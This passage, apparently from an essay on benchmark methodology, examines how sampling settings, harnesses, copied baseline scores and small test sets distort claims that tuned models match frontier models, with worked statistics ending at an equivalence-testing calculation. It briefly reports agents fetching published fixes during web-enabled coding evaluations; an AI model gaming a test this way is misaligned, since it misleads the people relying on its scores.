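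Hardware and the program that runs the model can change the text it produces, even at a temperature of zero. Computers round off numbers, and different chips and programs add them up in a different order, so the last digits of a probability can differ. If two candidate words are almost tied, that is enough to change the choice, and everything after it may change too. Verma changed only the routine that computes attention and got different text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Different text often contains the same answer, so the effect on scores is usually smaller, but it isn't always small. Verma cites *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running it.

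### The 2025 sweeps

Hochlehnert and colleagues made the widest set of controlled measurements for models tuned on mathematics. They first listed the settings behind the published AIME scores of 21 models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from 1 to 64. They then tested nine of the better-known small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, changing one factor at a time on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition with 40 problems) and MATH500.

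| What they changed | Largest effect on one model's score |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster (five, with different chips and memory) | 8 points |
| Harness (two, on AIME 2024) | 4.5 points |

Higher temperatures generally improved scores but made them less stable. Higher top-p values improved scores without making them less stable. Shorter output limits lowered the scores of all three models on which Hochlehnert and colleagues tried them. Leaving out the chat template lowered scores most for instruction-tuned models.

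These effects are large compared with the differences these tests are meant to measure. In the same study, the best model tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B gained about eight points on AIME 2024. But chance inflates the figures in the table because they are maxima. On a 30-problem exam, ten-run averages at eleven settings would typically spread over about five points by chance alone, and averages from five clusters would spread over about four. The 15-point effect of temperature is well beyond that. The 8-point effects of top-p and the cluster are less certain, although scores generally rose with top-p across models, which suggests that some of the top-p effect is real.

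The evidence on harnesses is weaker still. S1.1-7B, a model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, scored 22.2 in one harness and 17.7 in the other, but each figure averages only three runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 in both. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the differences between harnesses as generally one or two points, but the difference was 4.5 points for the first model and zero for the second.

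Part of the 8 points comes from extreme settings that few testers would use, such as a top-p of 0.1, and has no bearing on published comparisons. A temperature of zero is relevant to those comparisons, because testers measured the published scores of several of the 21 models at zero and most of the others at 0.6.

### Do newer models react as strongly?

The models in these sweeps are small and date from 2025 or earlier. Measurements from 2026 mostly show weaker effects of temperature within the usual range. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), varying the temperature between 0.6 and 1.2 changed a model's average over four mathematics competitions by less than two points, and its score on any one competition by about four at most. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions that test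 recall. Each model's rate of complete recall changed by at most half a point, and the ranking stayed the same.

*3DCodeBench* (2026) tested closed models on writing programs that draw three-dimensional objects. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each scored about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, and worst at 2. The smaller Flash Lite did clearly best at 0.7. If weaker models are generally more sensitive to temperature, a poor choice is more likely to hurt the small model in a comparison than the frontier generalist. One model family is limited evidence for that. These studies also use different tasks from the 2025 sweeps, which may partly explain the weaker effects.

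### Agents and their harnesses

An agent's harness also shortens the conversation when it gets too long and determines when the agent stops working, so it has more ways to affect the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software engineering tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

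Agents' results also vary a lot between runs of the same setup. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured both this variation and the effect of the harness by running seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeating runs in the same harness. On 45 hard programming tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, as did rerunning the same harness. No harness led on average across the models.

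Qwen3.8-27B was one exception. On a larger set of 445 tasks, it scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two programs, probably because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when the output limit cuts off a reply. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but its two scores were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

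*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also finds that harness effects are usually small. Over 642 tasks and three open models, the harness explains 0.3% of the variation in outcomes and the model 2.7%. When pass rates are between 20% and 80%, a 0.3% share still means that a harness can place scores two or three points above or below the average, which can decide a narrow win.

Tuned models may be more vulnerable to a change of harness than these results suggest, because agents adapt to the harness they train in. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the base models varied far less. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), training likewise shifted a model's choice of actions towards what worked best in the training harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites gains of 0.6 to 22.6 points from training the same model,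 depending on the harness. When a paper compares a tuned agent with a frontier generalist in the harness where the tuned agent trained, the tuned agent has had another form of practice on the test task.

### Identical settings or the best settings?

Giving two models identical settings can still make a comparison unfair, because any shared setting will suit one model better. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a harness, built automatically around a 30-billion-parameter model, that lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 points. Using that harness for both models would have been a poor way to compare them.

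Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. But the best score found in such a search is likely to be too high, because it is partly luck. Suppose a model's true score on AIME is 30% at every temperature, and a single run typically misses that by about five points in either direction. A tester who tries eleven temperatures, once each, and reports the best score will get about 38% on average. Averaging ten runs at each temperature reduces that to between 32% and 33%. The error largely cancels if testers run the same search for both models, but often they run it only for the tuned one.

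Keeping the settings fixed across tasks limits how much luck can inflate the scores, since the tester can't pick the luckiest settings for each of the six benchmarks. The recommendation would be safer if the tester also had to choose the settings on separate practice problems, such as older exams, and freeze them before the test. Orly and colleagues give some reason to think this would work. They find that when a model gets several attempts per question, the best temperature depends more on the number of attempts than on how hard the questions are, so the practice problems needn't closely match the test in difficulty.

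*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did the equivalent for agents, running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 39.2 points, partly because it kept calling file-reading tools that one of the harnesses didn't have. Yao and colleagues then used some of the tasks to choose a harness for each model and tested the choice on the rest. Compared with one shared harness, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points and left the average score practically unchanged. Each combination ran only once, so the choices were noisy. Still, scores seem to be little lower on average with a sensible shared harness, provided the tester checks for pairings of model and harness that fail outright.

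*AIDABench* (2026) instead uses the settings that each provider recommends, such as a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.6 for a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max. This prevents the tester from tuning the settings to the benchmark. But the developer of a fine-tuned model may already have done so, if it recommends the settings that scored best on that benchmark.

### What closed systems hide

For many frontier models, the tester can't choose the temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested 0.5 for every model, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accepts only 1.0. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts 33 models that reject or ignore the setting and keeps them in the study, because dropping OpenAI's reasoning models would remove much of the frontier. When the frontier model's temperature is fixed, a search over temperatures can inflate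 only the open model's score. The fixed temperature isn't necessarily a handicap, since the company presumably chose a value that works.

Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before it answers, is often the more important setting. Many companies let the user choose it, and the default may be low or, as with GPT-5.4 in Christou and Tsoumakas's study, none. "GPT-5.4" on a chart can therefore refer to several configurations with different abilities and costs, so anyone publishing a comparison needs to state which one they tested.

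Tools can matter even more. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found from the agents' records that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of trials, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. An outsider may have no such record if a company runs searches or code on its own servers before it sends a reply.

Companies also withdraw closed models, sometimes before a test can be rerun on them. Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may hurt performance on complex tasks. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) used 0.7 in a physics test, but by the time of the rerun Google had withdrawn the Pro version, and only its successor was available.

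Frontier scores can still be reproduced despite these obstacles. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that a carefully built harness, without tuning to individual tasks, matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases, allowing for chance.

### One attempt against several

A model can score higher simply by getting more attempts. In majority voting, it answers several times and the commonest answer counts. In best-of-n, it answers $n$ times and a checker picks one of the answers. If the checker always recognises a right answer, the chance of success is

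$$1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

where $p$ is the chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The table shows what five attempts do for a single problem. The voting column assumes that every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, so the right answer needs at least three votes.

| Chance in one attempt | Majority vote of five | Best of five, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
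| 60% | 68% | 99% |

Two identical models that each solve a problem 60% of the time would appear eight points apart if one were scored on the majority vote of five answers and the other on a single answer. The gap would be 39 points if the first model instead got credit whenever any of its five answers was correct. Voting lowers the score on problems where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, but it helps more than the table shows if the wrong answers differ from one another.

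The number of attempts can change how far one model leads another, even when both get the same number. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared tuned models with the models they started from on AIME 2024, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. DeepScaleR's lead was 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. S1.1-7B's lead over an untuned Qwen model grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points.

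Giving one model more attempts than another can be reasonable when the claim is about deployment. Preply, for example, could run its tuned model many times for the price of one GPT-5.4 answer. The fair comparison is then between systems of equal cost, with any voting or checking counted as part of the system. But best-of-n works only if something can identify the right answer. A programmer can often test five versions of a program, but a firm that gets five different categories for an invoice still needs someone to choose one.

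## What goes wrong when scores are copied from other reports?

Many comparison tables include scores copied from launch announcements or earlier papers. A team tests its own model but copies a rival's score, usually because of the cost of testing. Running six benchmarks sixteen times each on ten rival models, for example, would take 960 test runs. Sometimes the team has no choice, because a company has withdrawn the model or never offered public access to it.

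A score copied from another report may come from a different prompt, temperature, output limit or harness than the tuned model's score. The test items may also differ if two benchmarks have similar names, and the company may have updated its model since the test. Reports that copy scores also tend to leave out the error bars. Even small differences could affect the comparison, because many claims to have matched a frontier system rest on small leads.

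### DeepScaleR and o1-preview

In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They announced that it surpassed o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, on the AIME 2024 competition, by 43.1% to 40.0%. However, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1-preview, reports a pass@1 of 44.6% for o1-preview on AIME 2024, which is 1.5 points above DeepScaleR's score.

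Others had used 40.0% before Luo and colleagues. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, credited o1-preview with 12 of the 30 problems and their own model with 13, and put "Surpassing O1-preview" in their subtitle. In January 2025, NovaSky's *Sky-T1* described a 32-billion-parameter model from a Berkeley laboratory as "on par" with o1-preview.

| Model | Its AIME 2024 score | o1-preview, as listed beside it | o1-preview, according to OpenAI |
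|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' model | 43.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 40.0 | 44.6 |

All three models fall between the two figures for o1-preview, so each is ahead or behind depending on which figure a reader copies.

DeepScaleR comes from the same laboratory as Sky-T1, and its table has the same two scores for o1-preview, 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 81.4 on MATH-500. Agentica's *DeepScaleR* (2025), the page for the model's code, leaves o1-preview's cells blank for the other three benchmarks. Luo and colleagues probably copied NovaSky's two scores, since a team that had run o1-preview itself could have filled in the blanks. NovaSky may well have measured its figures or found them somewhere other than OpenAI's table, because its score for o1-preview on the science test GPQA-Diamond (75.2) matches neither of the two that OpenAI published (73.3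 for single attempts and 78.3 for majority voting).

Neither AIME figure is clearly better. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for test-time computation unless it stated otherwise, and customers using o1-preview may not have got the same setting. But 40.0% is exactly 12 problems out of 30, which suggests a single run, and single runs of such models are often five points off their average. The two figures may therefore not conflict. Outsiders can no longer check, because OpenAI has retired o1-preview from its API.

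DeepScaleR's own score is uncertain as well. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the model, it averaged 37.0% over ten runs, which leaves four possible verdicts:

| DeepScaleR's lead, in points | o1-preview at 40.0 | o1-preview at 44.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR at 43.1 (its developers) | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| DeepScaleR at 37.0 (retest) | −3.0 | −7.6 |

Three of the four go against DeepScaleR. That doesn't prove that o1-preview was better, because Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test it, so the bottom row also compares scores from different experiments. DeepScaleR got 87.8% on MATH-500 in both tests and did slightly better in the retest on the three remaining benchmarks, so the retest wasn't simply harsher. Its starting model scored almost the same on AIME 2024 both times (28.8 and 28.7), so DeepScaleR's gain from training on that benchmark fell from 14.3 points to 8.3 in the retest.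 Hochlehnert and colleagues still judged it the only robust improvement among the models trained by reinforcement learning from that starting point.

The release supports the claim that a cheap recipe improved a small model, but it doesn't establish that the model had overtaken o1-preview in competition mathematics. o1-preview also wasn't the best system in OpenAI's own table, where the full o1 scored 74.4%.

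### When only one side gets new test software

NovaSky later revised its table, and the revision shows what happens to a borrowed or outdated score when the test changes around it. These are the MATH-500 scores in the original announcement and in NovaSky's *SkyThought* (2025), the page for its code:

| Model | First table | Revised table |
|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 82.4 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its starting model | 76.2 | 81.4 |
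| QwQ, an open reasoning model | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| o1-preview | 81.4 | 81.4 |

The three open models' scores rose by 4.0 to 6.8 points, presumably because NovaSky had improved its prompts or its marking, while o1-preview's score did not change. Sky-T1's lead over o1-preview grew from one point to five without any further training. The starting model, which has no special training in reasoning, now appears to equal o1-preview.

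If o1-preview's score had risen as much as the others, it would have reached 85.4 to 88.2. OpenAI reports 85.5, which Huang and colleagues also list for MATH-500. The 81.4 therefore looks too low, though the reason is unclear from these figures. Replacing it with 85.5 cuts DeepScaleR's lead on MATH-500 from 6.4 points to 2.3.

Even for open models, which anyone can test, published scores can differ by more than most claimed leads. The developers of STILL-3, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, reported 39.3% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 34.7%, and the DeepScaleR table lists 32.5%. Copying the lowest of these scores instead of the highest would add 6.8 points to another model's lead over STILL-3. In standardised runs by Tu and colleagues, the result differed from the developers' figure by 7.9 points. They warn that such gaps combine several causes, since one team may average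 over many attempts while another reports a single one.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

Comparing a paper's results with scores copied from other reports can also reveal errors. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, several of which reported large gains from training with strange rewards or almost no data. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score published by the model's developers or an independent test. Most of the papers had reported far too low a score for the untrained model. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one does in a proper test.

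These claims were about gains over a starting model, not about matching a frontier system. A low starting score makes a training method look better than it is, but it doesn't change the trained model's score or the gap between that model and a frontier generalist.

The best-known of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little to do with the right answer. Even random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, not far short of the 28.8 points from correct rewards. But the paper had the untrained model at about 49%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Replacing the starting score gives a different picture:

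| What the training rewarded | Gain reported, from about 49% | Gain if the start was 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| Agreement with the model's commonest answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 | about 1 |

With the higher starting score, random rewards achieve less than half of what correct ones do, instead of three-quarters.

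A second paper reported that training on a single example raised the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains*, a summary of the audit by Baobao Algorithm Notes. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the model before this training, which would cut the gain from about 38 points to 22. They also measured 74.7% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, so training on the single example roughly matched a model that was already available.

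Some of the audit's comparisons favor the untrained model, because Qwen's developers put solved examples in the prompt for their official scores and the papers often didn't. Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning ought at least to raise scores more than a few examples in the prompt do.

### Could better test software lift both scores?

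One of a reader's two objections to the audit was that the 49% score looked believable, because the Qwen developers themselves had reported 55.4% for the untrained model when the prompt included four solved examples. The auditors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH benchmark, not MATH-500, and that two other papers had found 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500.

They were right that the two benchmarks shouldn't be mixed, but mixing them probably explains little of this gap. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the 5,000 in the full test. Random sampling would typically move a score by about two points, but the gap between 55.4 and 64.3 is almost nine. Prompting is a likelier cause. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) finds that putting questions in a chat template lowers the scores of untrained Qwen models, and that the gains from reinforcement learning mostly restore the scores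 they get without the template.

The other, more serious objection is that the auditors never tested the trained models. A better harness that adds 15 points to the untrained model's score might add 15 to the trained model's as well. The reported gain would then stay the same, and the last column of my table would be wrong.

The auditors agreed that retesting both sides would be ideal, but the papers' trained models had not been released. They said their main point was that if changing the test settings can raise accuracy this much, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning at all. The reader fairly took the audit to show that the papers had given too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were wrong. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the audit as an attempted replication that failed to find improvements, but the auditors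 only compared published scores.

For *Spurious Rewards*, though, both scores are unlikely to rise equally. The model trained on correct rewards reached about 78%, so another 15 points would put it at 93%. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, which scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. The developers' own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Some models built on the same base scored above 90%, but they had learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. The three reinforcement-learning models gained 12 to 15 points, close to the 14 points in the table for correct rewards. So reinforcement learning did improve this model, but probably by about half as much as the paper reported.

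*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate over what causes the remaining gain from random rewards, perhaps six points, and considers it open. One explanation is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Other explanations are that the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already had, or that strong models improve under almost any reward.

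In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) collected answers from models released by other teams, before and after reinforcement learning, and marked each answer twice. The first marking used rules copied from public test software, which mostly look for the answer in a special box. The second accepted any clearly stated answer, with or without a box. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, four 7-billion-parameter models gained an average of 22.5 points after reinforcement learning by the first marking and 4.0 by the second. The gain shrank because the models had been giving answers such as "The correct answer is B" without a box before reinforcement learning, so the second marking raised their earlier scores much more than their later ones.

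The size of the effect depends on the test and the model. On MATH-500, nearly all the answers that Lyu's rule could read were in boxes both before and after training, so the choice of rule made almost no difference. The choice also barely mattered for a 32-billion-parameter model with a different training recipe.

Weak baselines also occur in other fields. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved certain differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers made the standard methods look worse than they are.

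### A software bug that spread by citation

A baseline can also be too low because of a training fault. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem in a group of papers on "mixed-policy" methods, which blend SFT and reinforcement learning instead of doing one after the other. The papers reported that blending worked better, but several had trained their SFT baselines with faulty software.

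The main bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program. A batch of examples often doesn't fit in a chip's memory, so DeepSpeed processes it in pieces, adds up the changes computed from each piece, and then updates the model. With a certain memory-saving option switched on, it used only the changes from the first piece of each batch. The bug didn't cause crashes, and it went unnoticed from September 2024 until Limozin and colleagues found it.

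A smaller bug made a program called OpenRLHF average errors incorrectly. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 2. The average over all tokens is 1.9, but the program would average the two averages and get 1.5, because it gave the short piece as much weight as the long one.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without each bug, three times each, and averaged its scores over six benchmarks:

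| Software for SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Only the averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| Only the DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| A separate program without either bug | 53.8 |

The last two rows agree, which is good evidence that the fixes are right. The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline, because the new methods ran on software without it. A paper on the Prefix-RFT method copied its baselines from an earlier paper on the LUFFY method, so the bug affected its comparison too. On the six mathematics benchmarks, correctly trained SFT averaged 52.2 without any reinforcement learning, more than the published averages for LUFFY (50.1) and Prefix-RFT (51.8).

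Limozin and colleagues also copy scores from other reports. Their main result is that SFT followed by reinforcement learning scores 57.0, 3.8 points above the best mixed-policy method, but they took that method's score of 53.2 from its own paper. Because of the cost, they retrained only two of the five rival methods, once each. When they retrained LUFFY, it scored 46.3, which is 3.8 points below its published score. A copied score can therefore be off by as much as the lead they report, although in LUFFY's case the error favoured the rival.

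The result for Llama-3.1-8B is much more reliable. The standard recipe scored 43.7, while the best rival's published score, from tests with a different chat template, was 21.5. The change of template is very unlikely to account for a gap that large. The two methods retrained for the comparison scored only 14.4 and 15.6 with the same template as the standard recipe.

### Old scores for changed models

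A copied score can also become outdated, because companies can update a model while keeping its name. A figure copied in June may describe a different model from the one customers use in December. A good report gives the exact version and the test date, but people who copy the score rarely include these details.

Changes in test software can also invalidate a team's own earlier results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran an old baseline on the same day as a new test, and a rate previously recorded as 24% came out as 1.1%. Marking the old answers with the current program gave 24.1%, so the marking hadn't changed. The cause was a default setting that had switched off the model's reasoning when it generated the new answers. This check required the old answers, which someone who copies a score from a company's announcement usually doesn't have.

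### When is a borrowed score good enough?

Borrowing a score is reasonable when the lead is much larger than differences in test conditions could plausibly produce, as with the Llama result. It is also reasonable when the model no longer exists, provided that the table marks the score as borrowed and gives its source, date and settings. If published scores for the rival model differ, the claim should hold against the highest one obtained with the same number of attempts. The rival's developers are often a good source for that score, since they know the model well and want it to do well. DeepScaleR's lead on MATH-500 holds against the highest such score, though only by 2.3 points, and its lead on AIME 2024 does not.

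For smaller leads, a tester can check whether the two sets of conditions are comparable by retesting a model that appears in both reports. If the result is close to the published score, that report's other scores are more likely to be usable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a good candidate on MATH-500 because three separate groups report a score of about 64%. A team that gets 49% with its own harness should find out why before copying anyone else's results.

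## How many runs does a claim of parity need?

Two testers who use the same model, prompt, settings and software will still usually get different scores. Some of the difference between a tuned model and a frontier generalist can therefore be luck, which comes from three places:

| Source of luck | What chance decides | What would reveal its size |
|---|---|---|
| The problems | Which problems ended up on the test | More problems of the same kind |
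| The evaluation seed | Which tokens the model happens to pick, and so whether it solves a borderline problem this time | Repeating the test |
| The training seed | The order of the training examples, and the attempts the model happened to make while it learned | Training the model again |

Repeating a test averages out random variation from the evaluation seed. It can't show how the model would do on other problems, or how well training the model again with the same recipe would work.

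### Thirty problems

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score that the model would get on an endless supply of similar problems. For one attempt at each of $n$ problems, with a share $p$ solved, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model solves 12 out of 30 problems, its score of 40% has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 8.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 17.5 points, either way, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. The formula is only approximate for so few problems.

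More runs help up to a point. Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt, and $\sigma_i^2 = x_i(1-x_i)$ the variance of a single attempt at it. If the tester runs the whole test $K$ times and averages, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

The first term is variation between problems, and the second is variation between repeated attempts at the same problem. Only the second shrinks as $K$ grows. In Miller's example the chances $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6 for a single run. These are the resulting 95% margins, in points:

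| Runs | 30 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±17.9 | ±4.4 |
| 2 | ±14.6 | ±3.6 |
| 10 | ±11.3 | ±2.8 |
| Unlimited | ±10.3 | ±2.5 |

One run on 500 problems is more than twice as precise as unlimited runs on 30. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recalls a test whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

The formulas assume that each problem is drawn independently. If a test asks several questions about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Published error bars often leave out some source of variation, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard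 errors from typical test pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### What ten runs can settle

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each to measure how much scores depend on the evaluation seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. They call these figures standard deviations, but in their later tests the standard deviation on AIME 2024 is mostly between 3 and 7 points, so 15 is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Averaging ten runs divides the error from the evaluation seed by √10, for example from 4.8 points to 1.5.

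The table shows how the models tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning did in their ten-run retest. The standard errors come from the published standard deviations:

| Model | AIME 2024, mean ± standard deviation | Gain over starting model | Standard error of gain | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | | |
| L1-Exact | 24.4 ± 3.3 | −4.3 | 1.8 | +1.7 |
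| L1-Max | 27.7 ± 4.2 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | +0.2 | 2.4 | +0.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | +2.6 | 2.9 | −0.8 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | +1.0 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | +3.3 | 2.4 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | +6.0 | 2.3 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | +7.6 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | +8.3 | 2.6 | +2.9 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but those gains almost disappear here. The L1 models are a special case because their developers trained them mainly to write shorter answers.

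An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so comparing averages with the spread of single runs can hide real differences. Hochlehnert and colleagues make this comparison in a chart on their first page. They go too far in suggesting that the methods don't significantly outperform the starting model because the tuned models' averages fall within the spread of its individual runs. By the standard errors above, DeepScaleR and FastCuRL are clearly ahead on these 30 problems, and the researchers accept this for DeepScaleR in their discussion. STILL-3's gain is 2.6 standard errors, which would be persuasive on its own but is less so as one of nine comparisons.

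DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 has a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points. That interval accounts only for random variation between runs, so it is appropriate for predicting a rerun of the same exam. To judge whether DeepScaleR is better at competition problems in general, we must also allow for a different set of 30 problems. This makes the gain much less certain, to a degree that depends on whether the two models tend to fail the same problems.

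### Comparing models problem by problem

Suppose models A and B take the same 100 problems. Both solve 51, both fail 39, A alone solves nine, and B alone solves one, so A leads by 60% to 52%. Only the ten problems with different results help show which model is better. They split nine to one in A's favor, which would be surprising if the models were equally good. If the two scores are instead treated as unrelated, the 8-point lead has a standard error of 7.0 points and looks as if it could easily be luck.

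A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference on each problem first and averaging afterwards. For single attempts its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the share of problems on which the models' results differ and $\delta$ is the difference in their scores. Here that is √((0.10 − 0.0064) / 100), or 3.1 points, less than half the unpaired figure. Miller calls the improvement "free", since it takes no extra runs, only a record of which problems each model solved.

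For DeepScaleR, the published means and standard deviations are enough for a rough calculation. The spread between runs gives the variation from the evaluation seed, and what is left of $p(1-p)$ is variation between problems. The 95% margin on the 8.3-point gain, for new problems of the same kind, then depends on how strongly the two models' chances of success are correlated across problems:

| Correlation | 95% margin on the gain |
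|---|---|
| 0 (same as no pairing) | ±18.2 |
| 0.5 | ±13.4 |
| 0.8 | ±9.4 |
| 0.9 | ±7.7 |

The gain is distinguishable from zero only if the correlation is above about 0.87, which is possible because one model was trained from the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues released the models' outputs, so anyone can calculate the actual correlation. DeepScaleR also beat its starting model on all five of the other benchmarks they used, though by only half a point on one, so a favorable set of problems in 2024 probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

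A tuned model and a frontier generalist from another company probably have less in common, so pairing will help less. The margin matters even for careful comparisons such as VibeThinker-3B's on AIME26, where averaging 64 runs removes almost all the random variation from the evaluation seed. Its lead of 2.6 points over Gemini 3 Pro amounts to less than one problem out of 30.

Miller concludes that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions. In his worked example, a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12, and correcting it gives about 730. Both numbers are far larger than the number of questions on an AIME exam.

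### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Many claims of parity rest on a failure to find a difference. If one model solves 12 of 30 problems and another solves 8, the gap is 13 points with a standard error of 12, so a standard test finds no significant difference. This doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the test could hardly have detected a gap smaller than 24 points. This reasoning also rewards teams for using bad tests, since the fewer problems they use, the more rivals they will appear to match.

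A claim of parity needs a test that puts the burden of proof on the other side. In equivalence testing, the researcher starts from the assumption that the models differ by an important amount and tries to reject it:

1. Before the test, choose an equivalence margin $m$, the largest difference that still counts as a match.
2. Run the test and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores.
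3. Claim a match only if the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

This procedure is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test rules out that the tuned model is worse by $m$ or more, and the other rules out that it is better by $m$ or more. Each test has a 5% error rate, so the interval is 90% rather than 95%.

Suppose that two models both score about 40%, the margin is 3 points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of confirming a match when the models really are equal. Without pairing, the number of problems needed is

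$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{8.57 \times 0.48}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}600$$

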